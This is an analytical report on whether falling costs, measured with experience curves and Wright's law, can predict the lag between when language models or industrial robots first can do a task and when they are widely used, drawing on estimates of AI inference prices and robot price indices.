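# Falling costs of AI software and of robots as predictors of deployment lag

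## What is an experience curve, and what would it mean for one to predict a deployment lag?

New machines usually come into ordinary use some years after someone first shows that they work, partly because of their price. The standard tool for forecasting the price of a new technology is the experience curve, which relates the cost of making a thing to how much of it people have already made. Suppose that today, for the first time, a language model (an AI system that reads and writes text) settles an insurance claim as well as a trained clerk, and a robot cleans a hospital room as well as a trained cleaner, but each costs far more than the worker's wage. The language model may come into ordinary use long before the robot, because the price of a fixed level of language-model ability has fallen several-fold a year, while robot prices have fallen by a few per cent to a few tens of per cent a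 year.

The capability date is when a machine first does a task to the required standard, regardless of cost. The deployment lag is the time from that date until the machine is used for a stated share of that work, such as a tenth or a half. The cost lag is the part of the deployment lag when the machine still costs more than a person doing the same task.

A price forecast can help predict only the cost lag. Even after the machine becomes cheap, regulators may not have approved it, or employers may have to rearrange the workplace around it. Some machines are cheaper than a human worker from the first day, so the cost lag is zero and the whole delay has other causes.

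### Wright's law

In 1936 Theodore Wright, director of engineering at the Curtiss-Wright aircraft company, published a plot of the labour that went into each aeroplane against the number already built. It suggested that unit cost fell by about 20% with each doubling of output, as Dosi, Grazzi and Mathew (2017) recount in *The cost-quantity relations and the diverse patterns of "learning by doing"*. The relationship now carries Wright's name:

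C = C0 (X/X0)^(-b)

Here X is cumulative production, the number of units the industry has ever made, and C is the cost of a unit at that point. C0 and X0 are the starting values of C and X, and b is a positive constant. Doubling X multiplies the cost by 2^(-b), so the learning rate, the percentage fall in cost per doubling, is 1 − 2^(-b). A learning rate of 20% corresponds to a b of about 0.32. At that rate, three doublings multiply cumulative production by eight and reduce the cost to 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, of its original value. Engineers also apply these formulas to things that nobody has built yet. For example, *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) uses them for the magnets and lasers of future fusion plants.

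The consulting firm BCG, which popularized the experience curve among managers, reported that in many industries costs fell 20–30% with each doubling of cumulative production, and said that this decline continued without limit. Later, larger datasets show a much wider range of rates.

### From doublings to years

To calculate an annual decline in cost from a learning rate, we also need to know how often cumulative production doubles. At a learning rate of 20%, cost falls by 20% a year if production doubles every year, about 7% a year if it doubles every three years, and about 2% a year if it doubles every ten. The three doublings in the example above would take three, nine or thirty years in these cases.

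In 1979 Devendra Sahal pointed out that a constant percentage fall in cost per doubling of cumulative production is equivalent to a constant percentage fall per year if cumulative production grows exponentially. If cost falls in proportion to e^(-mt) and cumulative production X grows in proportion to e^(gt), then t equals ln(X)/g plus a constant. Substituting this into the cost equation makes cost proportional to X^(-m/g), which is Wright's law with b = m/g. Conversely, a constant b and steady growth in production give a steady annual decline in cost. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues checked this on 62 technologies. Cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, and the measured values of b clustered tightly around m/g.

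The two measures are interchangeable only for someone who knows the growth rate, and growth rates vary enormously. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimated both for 51 products. Converted from logarithms into percentages, a few of their estimates are:

| Product | Time for cumulative production to double | Learning rate | Annual decline |
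|---|---|---|---|
| Neoprene rubber | 46 years | 63% | 2% |
| Transistors | 1.2 years | 44% | 39% |
| Solar panels | 2.2 years | 23% | 11% |
| Laser diodes | 0.8 years | 17% | 25% |
| Wind turbines | 1.9 years | 5% | 4% |

Neoprene has the steepest curve of the five but the slowest fall in price. Its learning rate is partly an artefact, because when output grows slowly, the estimate depends heavily on a guess about how much factories had made before the record began. Laser diodes have a learning rate below Wright's 20%, yet their price fell by a quarter every year because cumulative production more than doubled annually. BCG noted that when a product's output stops growing, each doubling of cumulative production takes longer than the last, so the annual decline fades towards zero.

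Using Wright's law to forecast a deployment lag is circular. The law gives a date only when combined with a forecast of production, but production depends on how many buyers have adopted the machine, which is what the forecaster is trying to predict.

### How well the curves have forecast

Nagy and colleagues ran the broadest early test. It covered 62 technologies, mainly from chemicals, computer hardware and energy, with annual series 10 to 39 years long. They compared six formulas by hindcasting, which meant fitting each formula to the data up to some past year and scoring its forecasts against what then happened. One formula, which combined cumulative production with a time trend, fitted the past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it. The other five produced 37,745 forecast errors in total.

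Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, but a plain exponential trend in time (a generalised Moore's law, named after the trend in computer chips) was almost as accurate. A formula based only on each year's output, which would capture pure economies of scale, was less accurate at short range. That suggests that accumulated production has some predictive value of its own. For all five formulas, the square root of the logarithmic error started between 0.16 and 0.19 and rose by about 0.025 for each further year ahead. With base-ten logarithms, this means a typical forecast is off by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and nearly 3 after twenty. The same study used data ending in 2009 to forecast the price of household solar electricity. The forecast was 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

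Lafond and colleagues set a harder test, fitting only six years of data at a time and forecasting up to twenty years ahead. They supplied Wright's law with the true future production, which no real forecaster has, but it still beat the time trend only slightly. This is because cumulative production adds up many years of output, so booms and slumps largely cancel out and the total closely tracks the passage of time. Alberth had earlier judged the curve more favourably in *Forecasting technology costs via the Learning Curve*, but the two later hindcasts agree with each other.

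The more useful product of this work may be an estimate of how wrong a forecast is likely to be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, modelled the cost of 53 technologies as a random walk around a downward trend. In the simplest version, the variance of the error in log cost, τ years ahead, is

σ² (τ + τ²/m)

where σ is the size of the year-to-year noise and m is the number of yearly changes on record. The τ stands for shocks still to come. The τ²/m stands for error in the estimated trend, and it dominates once the forecast reaches further ahead than the record reaches back. Wright's law obeys the same formula when production grows steadily.

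After a correction for noise that carries over from one year to the next, the forty-year solar record used by Lafond and colleagues implies that the price after ten years will be about 30% of its starting level, with a 95% interval from about 9% to about 97%. One standard deviation of the forecast error equals about five years of price decline at solar's trend rate. With the same noise but only six years of data, about the length of the price records for language models and humanoid robots, it would equal nearly eight years. The same price error shifts the predicted date less when prices fall faster. If prices fall five-fold a year, an error of a factor of 2.5 shifts the date by about seven months.

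### What the curves leave out

Most of these series record prices, because firms seldom publish their costs. But prices can fall without any progress in manufacturing if a maker's margin shrinks. Dosi and colleagues checked this on 1,620 Indian firms that each made a single product, and found that a 1% change in unit cost went with a 0.95% to 0.99% change in price. This supports using prices as a proxy for costs in established manufacturing, but less so in a young industry, where firms may sell at a loss to win the market. BCG recommended pricing new products as low as necessary to dominate their segment, and cited the experience curve as the reason.

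A related mistake is to use a component's experience curve for the whole system. *A critical assessment of learning curves for solar and wind power technologies* gives the example of solar panels, which made up a much smaller share of the cost of a solar installation than they had a few years earlier. Anyone who applies the panels' rate of cost decline to the full installation will probably mispredict how installations spread. The same caution applies to using a robot arm's curve for the factory cell around it.

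Learning rates also shift over a technology's life. *Non-Constant Learning Rates in Retrospective Experience Curve Analyses*, a study from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, found that the curves of five out of eight energy technologies bent downwards partway along, and linked each bend, to some degree, to public programmes that promoted deployment. *The paradox of faster learning and slower cost reduction as technologies mature*, by Wang, Jakhmola and colleagues, found that the learning rate rose in 35 of 49 series as a technology passed from its formative phase into accelerating growth, and in 10 of 17 as growth then settled down. The annual rate of cost decline rose in about half the series at the first transition, but in only 6 of 19 at the second. Slower growth in deployment would produce that pattern, since each doubling then takes longer. The annual decline early in a technology's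 life is therefore a poor guide to the decline at maturity, even where the learning rate does not fall.

Some products do not get cheaper as cumulative output grows. Dosi and colleagues followed the prices of products made by Indian manufacturers between 1988 and 2012. With each doubling of a firm's cumulative output, washing machines became 23% cheaper and passenger cars 11% cheaper, but material-handling equipment became about 52% more expensive. Generators and several kinds of industrial machinery also rose in price. Firms probably moved to better products, which raised the average price even though the cost of a given quality fell. The evidence for this is circumstantial, since the data do not describe the products in detail. Rising prices were more common among firms that spent more on research, and in sectors that supply specialised machinery or rely on science. Robots belong to this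 kind of industry, so a flat robot price may hide progress. A fair comparison with software requires a quality-adjusted price, meaning one corrected for improvements in the product.

### Does production cause the fall?

The most serious doubt about experience curves is whether growing production causes costs to fall. Cheaper goods sell more, so falling prices may also cause production to grow. A small model in Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, illustrates the problem. Suppose progress elsewhere in the economy cuts a product's cost by 5% a year regardless of how many units are made. Suppose also that each 1% fall in price raises sales by 1%, and that demand grows by a further 5% a year for unrelated reasons. Production then grows by 10% a year while cost falls by 5%. A regression of cost on cumulative production gives b = 0.5, an apparent learning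 rate of 29%, even though experience has not reduced the cost.

In most industries, adding a time trend to the regression fails to separate the effects of experience and time, because the two rise together when production grows exponentially. Sahal's result arises for the same reason.

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer got around this problem by studying American military production during the Second World War, when orders depended far more on military need than on price. Defence spending rose almost thirty-fold between 1940 and 1942, and output then levelled off and fell, so experience no longer grew in step with time. Production of Ford's M-20 armoured car, for example, peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped steeply by the following spring, yet the hours of labour per car kept falling.

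They assembled three datasets and estimated the effects of experience and of a time trend together. The trend represents improvements that happen over time regardless of how much of a product is made, such as better methods from other industries.

| Wartime data | Learning rate, net of the time trend | Share of the cost fall due to the time trend |
|---|---|---|
| Labour hours: 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 14% | 33% |
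| Unit costs: 523 military products | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices: indices for branches of the War Department | 7% | 54% |

When experience is the only explanation considered, labour hours fall by Wright's 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, so part of that fall seems to reflect the time trend. The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), concludes that experience and outside progress mattered about equally.

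This is probably the best evidence available, but the exact split is uncertain. The effect of experience on contract prices disappears if the analysis gives each branch its own time trend. The shares also depend on estimates of how much factories had built before the war, although Lafond and colleagues could not push the trend's share above about 70% without implausible assumptions. Results varied widely between products. An earlier study of Boeing's B-17 bomber plant, which they discuss, found that productivity stopped improving once production slowed, the opposite of what happened with the M-20. Wartime factories also mostly made fixed designs, whereas robot makers keep changing theirs.

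The split between experience and other causes matters most to a cost lag at the start, when a machine is too expensive for anyone to buy in quantity. If experience were the only cause of falling costs, a machine without buyers would stay expensive indefinitely. If half of the usual decline has other causes, the machine's cost still falls, but at about half the usual pace, so the wait is about twice as long. On the labour-hours figures, it would be three times as long. A subsidy, or a few early customers with unusually expensive labour to replace, could shorten the wait.

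## How fast does a fixed level of language-model capability get cheaper?

GPT-4 cost about $37.50 per million tokens when OpenAI released it in March 2023. A token is a short piece of text, usually a little less than a word, and AI companies charge by the number of tokens a model reads and writes. By May 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash answered hard science questions at least as well for $0.13 per million. Both prices come from a dataset by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Such comparisons give the fixed-capability price, the lowest price at which any available model reaches a set level of performance.

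To estimate how fast the price falls, a researcher picks a benchmark (a standard test for AI models) and a score on it, such as GPT-4's 33% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. The researcher then finds, for each date, the cheapest model that had achieved at least that score, and fits an exponential trend to those prices. For GPT-4's score, the record contains six models and ends in December 2024 with Microsoft's Phi 4, at $0.12. The fitted price falls by a factor of about 40 each year.

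The fitted rate is not very reliable. The first and last prices on the list imply that the price fell about 27x a year, and the fitted trend is steeper only because it starts above GPT-4's actual price and ends below Phi 4's. Nearly all of the fall also came in the first fourteen months, and the price barely moved over the next seven.

Epoch AI published this analysis in March 2025, covering six benchmarks and several score levels on most of them. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. The slowest decline was for GPT-3.5 Turbo's level on a general-knowledge test, where the price fell from $2.00 to $0.07 in 19 months. The fastest was for GPT-4o's level on GPQA Diamond, a rate based on only four models over seven months. Annualising such a short record magnifies the effect of when models happened to be released. Epoch AI also cautioned that the fastest declines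 were recent and might not persist.

### The price of a token and the cost of an answer

Epoch AI's early estimate tracked the price per token, but the cost of completing a task also depends on how many tokens the model uses, which varies greatly. If a new model charges a fifth as much per token as an old one but uses ten times as many tokens, each answer costs twice as much. This became a practical problem in late 2024 with the arrival of reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer.

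Token prices can also understate how fast a fixed level of capability gets cheaper. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 on a low-effort setting needed about 5 million. Jean-Stanislas Denain, who gives this example in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), estimates that the overall cost fell roughly threefold in eight months, or about 5x a year. Since the number of tokens fell more than eightfold, the price per token must have nearly tripled.

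Denain also wrote that Epoch AI's earlier estimate "isn't ideal evidence" for the cost of a given capability. The estimate left out reasoning models, and he thought it was probably unusually vulnerable to being skewed by models that do better on benchmarks than in practical use.

### Measuring the cost of a whole benchmark run

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, dealt with the token problem by pricing complete benchmark runs. They multiplied the lowest token price any provider offered by Epoch AI's count of the tokens each model had used. The historical prices came from archived pages of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares models. The data run from April 2024 to November 2025 and cover a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, GPQA Diamond, and SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs.

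For each benchmark they fitted this equation:

log(cost of run) = β0 + β1 × logit(score) + β2 × t + error

Here t is time in years, and logit(score) is ln(s/(1 − s)) for a score s between 0 and 1. The logit stretches the top of the scale, so going from 90% to 95% counts as a bigger improvement than going from 50% to 55%. The coefficient β2 is the yearly change in log cost among models with the same score, so cost falls by a factor of e^(−β2) a year.

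Their main results use only models that improved on each earlier model in score or cost, since a buyer who cares about cost would ignore the rest.

| Benchmark | Annual fall, best-value models | 90% interval | Price points | Annual fall, all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3x | 2.4x to 11.5x | 53 | 3.8x |
| AIME (mock) | 11.7x | 5.3x to 25.9x | 42 | 7.0x |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7x | 0.7x to 32.2x | 13 | 1.6x |

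A factor below 1 means the cost rose, so the SWE-bench result is compatible with no progress. This is unfortunate because, of the three, fixing software is the closest to paid work.

The other two intervals are probably also too narrow. Gundlach and colleagues counted each new price for a model as a separate data point, but the equation assumes independent errors, and the errors for two prices of the same model are likely to be related. They also excluded cases where a model's price rose. They attributed these rises to cheap providers withdrawing old models, which is reasonable, but excluding them may make the fall in prices look slightly steeper.

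Even so, these estimates are better than Epoch AI's first ones, and much lower than most of them. Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons for the gap. They counted the extra tokens that reasoning models use, they had almost ten times as many models per benchmark, and their data begin in 2024, after what may have been an unusually fast early phase.

The rate also depends heavily on the level of capability. Among models grouped by GPQA score, the cost fell by a factor of 31 a year in the highest band and only 1.7 in the lowest. No good fit was found for the 40% to 60% band, because the price dropped suddenly. A forecaster who applies a single rate to every task will therefore be badly wrong about some of them.

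### How much is algorithms, hardware and margins?

Gundlach and colleagues then tried to separate the causes of the fall in prices. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so many hosts can offer the same one, and competition should keep its price close to the cost of computing. If the prices of all models fall faster than those of open-weight models, the difference may come from shrinking profit margins. The researchers divided the open-weight rate by the yearly improvement in hardware and attributed the result, about 3x a year, to better algorithms.

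The hardware step contains a small error. Their adjusted figures come from dividing by about 1.43, which is correct if the cost of a given amount of computing falls by 30% a year, since 1/0.7 is 1.43. But the title of the Epoch AI analysis they cite says that performance per dollar *improves* by around 30% a year. That makes the correct divisor 1.3, and the fall in cost about 23%. With 1.3, their figures split as follows, where the three factors multiply to give the total:

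| Annual factor | GPQA Diamond | AIME (mock) |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1.3x | 1.3x |
| Margins (all models compared with open-weight ones) | 1.2x | 2.5x |
| Algorithms (the remainder) | 3.5x | 3.6x |
| Total fall | 5.3x | 11.7x |

The correction raises the contribution of algorithms from a little over 3x to about 3.5x, a change well within the error range. Algorithms remain the largest factor on both benchmarks, and a later section covers why they improve so much faster than machines. The margin factor is much less certain because it is small on one benchmark and large on the other.

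The remainder also includes anything the other two factors miss. If hosts of open-weight models cut their margins, or ran at a loss to win customers, the resulting price drop would be counted as algorithmic progress. The result also depends on looking only at best-value models. Across all open-weight models, the cost of a given GPQA score fell by 1.2x a year, with an interval that includes a rise, which leaves no decline to attribute to algorithms after accounting for hardware.

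### The newest estimate

The most recent estimate is that the cost of a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of 13 each year. It comes from *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), a report for Epoch AI that covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. The report tracks the cheapest way to reach each score across different models, reasoning settings and token budgets. Its estimate therefore includes savings that list prices don't reflect, such as those from running a strong model for a shorter time.

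A model in OpenAI's o3 series, released in January 2025, could score 75% on GPQA Diamond at about $0.30 a question, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of that report. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall, or about 80x a year. That rate is far above the average. Costs fell 7x to 10x a year on the games and 16x to 19x on mathematics.

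Roodman and Bye's finding that the cost of reaching a given score falls more slowly over time is more useful for predicting a deployment lag. The cost falls at a rate of 75x a year when a model first reaches the score, and at 4.7x a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability, until competitors catch up. The slowdown may also explain much of the gap between Gundlach and colleagues' score bands, since models reached the highest scores most recently.

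Open-weight models, where margins should matter least, became cheaper by 4.6x to 4.7x a year in Gundlach and colleagues' data, almost exactly the rate Roodman and Bye found for two-year-old scores. The intervals are wide enough that the match could be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect if the steep early price drop comes mostly from a shrinking premium and the later decline mostly from technical progress.

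The evidence is much weaker for long agent tasks, in which a model works for hours with tools and little supervision. None of Roodman's five benchmarks tests such tasks, and the SWE-bench figure rests on 13 price points. A reader commenting on Roodman and Bye's summary objected that open-ended work also needs retries, checks and a person to sign off on the result, and expected the cost of all that to fall much more slowly than 13x a year. This seems right when a person still has to check the output, because that person's wage does not fall with the price of tokens.

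### Why broader price indices fall more slowly

Some studies of the same market report much slower declines. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) divided models by price per million input tokens into economy (below $0.50), middle ($0.50 to $5) and flagship (above $5) tiers, and fitted an exponential to each.

| Tier | Half-life of the price | Equivalent annual fall | Share of price variation the trend explains |
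|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 1.10 years | 1.9x | 19% |
| Middle | 1.55 years | 1.6x | 31% |
| Flagship | 3.59 years | 1.2x | 3% |

Du's tiers group models by price rather than capability, so price trends within a tier can hide how fast a fixed capability gets cheaper. As the price of GPT-4's level of ability fell from $30 to well under $0.50, it moved from the flagship tier to the economy tier, and newer, better models replaced it at the top. Du did not apply the tier boundaries strictly, and the path given as typical of the middle tier runs from GPT-4 at $30 in March 2023 to GPT-4.1 at $2 in April 2025. That is a fall of 3.7x a year, more than twice the fitted rate for the tier, and the later model was better. Du's half-lives therefore describe how the price paid by a given type of customer changes over time, and are a poor guide to how long a given ability stays expensive.

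Du is more informative about competition. Prices began falling faster around May 2024, when OpenAI launched GPT-4o and the Chinese company DeepSeek entered the market at $0.14 per million tokens. The evidence for this change is weaker than the reported p-value of 0.005 suggests, because Du chose the date by searching for the strongest break in the trend. In early 2025 DeepSeek offered a reasoning model at $0.55 while OpenAI charged $15 for its own. Du concludes that the premium for reasoning reflected market power rather than cost, but this follows only if DeepSeek was not selling at a loss.

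A more careful index also shows a slow decline. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) estimated a single capability score for each of 782 models from their results on 64 benchmarks, and used regressions to find how token prices changed at constant capability. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price fell by about 40% a year (a factor of 1.7), with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Individual models' list prices fell by only 7% a year. Companies seldom cut the price of an existing model, so most of the gain came when a new model offered more capability at a similar price. Half of the total fall came in two months of 2025, and the index did not fall from January to July 2026.

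Zhu's index measures something different from the threshold studies. It gives every listing equal weight, including expensive ones that few people buy, and it tracks the price of tokens, not of finished tasks. But these differences cannot fully explain the gap in results. Zhu also tracked the cheapest model above a fixed capability level, much as Epoch AI had, and found that the price fell only 1.6x a year when the level was the January 2025 median and 2.3x a year when it was the cutoff for the top quarter. Some of the remaining gap is probably because these levels were no longer new. Half the models on sale in January 2025 already exceeded the median level, so the early premium had gone.

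Heavily used models seem to get cheaper much faster than the average listing. For 56 models with usage records for 2025, Zhu's method gave a price decline of about 7x a year, or about 22x when heavily used models counted for more. Both estimates have wide intervals and cover a single marketplace.

Zhu also tried to build an index of the price per completed task, which would have been the best check on the 13x figure. The attempt failed because the only token counts came from the summer of 2026, and Zhu had to apply them to all earlier months. The results are compatible with either a rise or a fall in the price per task.

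The test scores are another weakness. Six of the nine benchmarks that Zhu could check showed signs that newer models may have seen the questions in training. Removing those six left the ranking of models almost unchanged, but under one of Zhu's statistical treatments it cut the estimated annual fall from 53% to 30%. The other estimates face the same problem. A cheap new model trained on the test questions can appear to match an older model that is better in actual use, which makes the fixed-capability price appear to have fallen further than it has.

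### The best models are getting more expensive to use

While a given benchmark score gets cheaper to reach, the cost of running the best model of the day has been rising. Gundlach and colleagues found that this cost rose by 3x to 18x a year, depending on the benchmark. Each trend is based on a handful of record-setting models, so the exact rates are unreliable, but the direction is clear. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at high effort on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

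The price of a fixed level of capability can fall while the cost of the best performance rises. If the price of running a model falls 10x but the next improvement in performance takes 100 times as much computation, the best result costs ten times more. Buying more computation accounts for a good part of recent progress on some tests. When Gundlach and colleagues held cost constant, GPQA scores among best-value models improved only about half as fast. The difference was much smaller on the mathematics and software benchmarks.

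Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has argued that this burden will last. In Denain's account, Ord thinks reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs. The gains therefore appear only if someone pays for those outputs every time. Developers can spread the cost of training over all their users, but not the cost of each answer.

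Ord also thinks that reinforcement learning is a poor substitute for longer outputs. He bases this on two charts OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. With 100 times more computation per answer, the model's score on a mathematics test rose from about 20% to about 80%. With 100 times more computation for reinforcement learning, it rose only from about 33% to about 66%. At that rate, raising the score from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning alone would take about 10,000 times more training computation.

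Denain agrees that harder tasks often need more steps and that the first models to manage them will be expensive to run, but he doubts that the tasks will stay expensive. Ord looked at models that were the best available when they were released, which shows how the frontier price changes but not how the price of a given ability changes afterwards. Denain estimates that the price of a given ability falls very roughly 5x to 10x a year. If the first AI able to rebuild the web interface of a complex economic model cost $50,000 to use for the job, a 10x annual fall would reduce the price to $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. A 5x annual fall would reduce it to $2,000 after two years.

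Denain replies mainly that the evidence on the returns to reinforcement learning is thin. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts, the charts show few data points, and better training methods can change the slope. In one study at a much smaller scale, a newer method improved more than twice as fast with added computation as an older one.

Denain seems to be right about any particular task, which is the case that matters for a cost lag. Ord's argument still matters for the start of the lag, because the frontier price determines how expensive a task is at its capability date. The fixed-capability rate determines how quickly it gets cheaper from there. If the frontier price rises 5x a year, a task that AI first manages next year will start out five times as expensive as one it first manages today. At a decline of 10x a year, it will take about eight months longer from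 its capability date to reach the same price. But harder tasks also tend to take people longer, so people may charge more to do them too. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Denain cites, makes the related point that even the initial cost of an AI matters only relative to what a person would charge.

### Token prices and GPU rents in 2026

The prices businesses paid for tokens fell sharply in 2026. A volume-weighted index from the data company Silicon Data dropped from $2.07 per million tokens in late May to below $1 in October, Phillips reported in *The AI boom has a new complication* (2026). Another index, from the corporate-card company Ramp, covers business spending on OpenAI and Anthropic and was down 48% from its February peak.

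These average prices fall when customers switch to a weaker model, even if no model gets cheaper, so they don't measure the price of a fixed level of capability. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports that the share of usage going to frontier models in Ramp's data fell from about 53% in early August to 45% by September. Longer agent sessions also lower the average, because they reuse a lot of stored text, which providers bill at a discount. Some of the fall did come from real price cuts. OpenAI reduced the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, and Anthropic announced cuts in August. These came too late to have much effect on Zhu's index, which ends in July.

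Phillips's sources also credit a shift to open-weight models. That shift cannot explain much of the fall in Ramp's index, because the index covers only OpenAI and Anthropic. Roytburg also reports that just 3.6% of businesses on Ramp's platform use open-source or Chinese models. Cheap rivals may still have pushed OpenAI and Anthropic to cut prices.

Businesses' willingness to switch to cheaper, less capable models is some evidence for Denain's side of the argument. If businesses needed the best model for everything, rising frontier prices would be a lasting burden, but many apparently do not need it. Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian told Roytburg that companies now set defaults that steer employees away from frontier models.

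Meanwhile the cost of renting GPUs, the chips that run these models, went up. Phillips, in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (2026), concludes that AI companies are selling below cost and that the gap is widening. The opposite movement of the two prices does not prove this on its own. The computing cost of a token is

GPU rent per hour ÷ tokens produced per GPU-hour

so it can fall while rents rise, provided that each GPU produces enough extra tokens. If rents went up by 20% and output per GPU-hour doubled, the cost of a token would fall by 40%. Output has probably risen, because developers keep finding ways to run models with less computation per token, as Denain notes, and customers have been moving to smaller models. Rising rents do mean that hardware, which had been helping prices to fall, was for a time pushing the other way. With token prices down by about half within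 months, margins were probably shrinking as well.

A shrinking margin can lower prices only for a limited time. A company that charges twice its costs can halve its price once, and after that the price can fall only as fast as the cost does. A company that already sells at a loss may have to raise its prices, or hold them while its costs fall. If margins and hardware both stopped contributing, Gundlach and colleagues' figures imply that prices would fall about 3.5x a year from algorithms alone. If rents also rose by 20% a year, prices would fall about 2.9x a year.

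That remaining decline could slow too. Denain expects that models below some size can't be capable general agents, however good their training. He also notes that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to be brittle and to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere, so people who need reliable work may never benefit from part of the measured price decline. For an ability that is a few years old, a decline of 3x to 5x a year is a safer assumption than 13x.

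## How fast have industrial robots become cheaper?

The robot arm has the longest price record of any machine that could bring AI into physical work. Factories have used arms since the 1960s, mostly to weld, assemble, paint and move parts. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade association, collects sales figures from nearly all manufacturers and for some years also published price indices.

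*Robots at Work* (Graetz and Michaels, 2015) used those indices for the United States, Germany, France, Italy, Britain and Sweden. Between 1990 and 2005, list prices fell by about half, or about 4.5% a year. Adjusted for improvements in the robots, prices fell to about a fifth of their 1990 level, or about 10% a year. At 10% a year, a tenfold fall in price takes about 22 years. It takes about 20 months if the price falls 4x a year, a plausible rate for a language-model ability that is a few years old.

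The 10% figure also depends heavily on the first three years. Graetz and Michaels found that the quality-adjusted price fell by around 50% between 1993 and 2005, which is only 5.6% a year. If the 2005 price was a fifth of the 1990 price, the price must have fallen by about 60% by 1993. The lower rate is probably a better guide to later price declines.

### What counts as a better robot

*Tracking the rise of robots* (Klump, Jurkat and Schneider, 2021) describes how the IFR adjusted robot prices for quality. Five multinational makers reported the list prices and technical characteristics of two clearly defined models each year. The IFR gave the control unit a 20% weight and took its price trend from the American producer price index for computers. It gave 40% to mechanical parts that improve over time, such as drives and sensors, and 40% to parts that stay the same, such as casings. For the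 improving parts, the IFR tracked maximum load, precision, speed and reach, and assumed that cost rises in proportion to improvements in them. From this it estimated what a robot with the characteristics of a 2005 model would have cost in earlier years.

This method could overstate or understate how much prices have fallen. A buyer whose conveyor belt runs at a fixed speed gains little from a faster arm, but the index still counts the extra speed as a price cut. On the other hand, the index misses any improvement outside its short list, such as software that lets an arm pick up objects it could not handle before.

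Exchange rates also distort the record. About 90% of robot makers came from Europe and Japan, and Klump and colleagues attribute a substantial part of the fall in dollar prices to currency movements. The IFR stopped producing the indices after 2005 because they took so much work and raised compliance problems, so the indices don't cover the last two decades.

Other estimates of the quality-adjusted price differ widely. In *The contribution of robots to productivity and GDP growth in advanced economies*, Cette, Spiezia and Nobile report annual declines between 1990 and 2005 of 11.1% for the United States and 28.6% for Japan. The Japanese figure can hardly be an annual rate, because it would put the 2005 price below 1% of the 1990 price. If it is the total decline over the period, the price fell by about 2% a year.

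Cette and colleagues also found some indirect evidence that robots improved faster than the price indices suggest. They used two methods to estimate how much robots had added to economic growth, and the one based on prices gave a much smaller estimate than the one based on Graetz and Michaels's productivity estimates. The price indices may understate how much robots improved, but Graetz and Michaels may also have overestimated the productivity effect, as later researchers have suspected.

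### Prices since 2005

For later years, the main measure is the average unit price, which is the industry's sales revenue in a country divided by the number of robots sold there. The figures below come from Klump and colleagues' series and are in dollars not adjusted for inflation. The annual declines are calculated from their first and last values.

| Market | 1990 | 2005 | 2019 | Annual decline to 2005 | Annual decline after 2005 |
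|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | $99,000 | $63,000 | $50,000 | 2.9% | 1.7% |
| North America | $112,000 | $60,000 | $53,000 | 4.1% | 0.9% |
| South Korea | $39,000 (1993) | $27,000 | $22,000 | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| China | no data | $51,000 (2007) | $32,000 | no data | 3.9% |

In the three markets with a long record, average prices fell more slowly after 2005 than before. But these averages are crude because they count every robot equally, whatever its size. Italy's average rose from $92,000 in 2005 to $173,000 in 2008, which must largely reflect a change in what Italian factories were buying or in how the figures were compiled. The IFR has noted that many recent sales are of smaller, cheaper robots, which pulls the average down even if no model gets cheaper.

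Average revenue per robot fell from $31,100 in 2018 to $25,600 in 2024, according to figures from the market research firm Interact Analysis reported in The Robot Report's *Global industrial robot market contracted 5.8% last year, reports Interact Analysis* (2025). The decline averaged 3.2% a year, though prices surged during the supply shortages of 2022. Interact Analysis attributes the decline to larger production volumes and fierce competition, in which many newer brands gave up profit to gain market share. Manufacturing costs have therefore probably fallen by less than prices.

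Data from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) imply a higher price than Interact Analysis reports. The IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that factories installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025, 11% more than the year before, so the 2024 total was about 540,000. Its *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) puts the market value of installations at $16.7 billion. If that value is for 2024, the average robot cost about $31,000, a fifth more than the Interact Analysis figure.

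These prices are not adjusted for inflation. American consumer prices rose by about 25% between 2018 and 2024, so the annual decline in Interact Analysis's figures was closer to 7% in real terms for an American buyer.

### Did robots keep improving?

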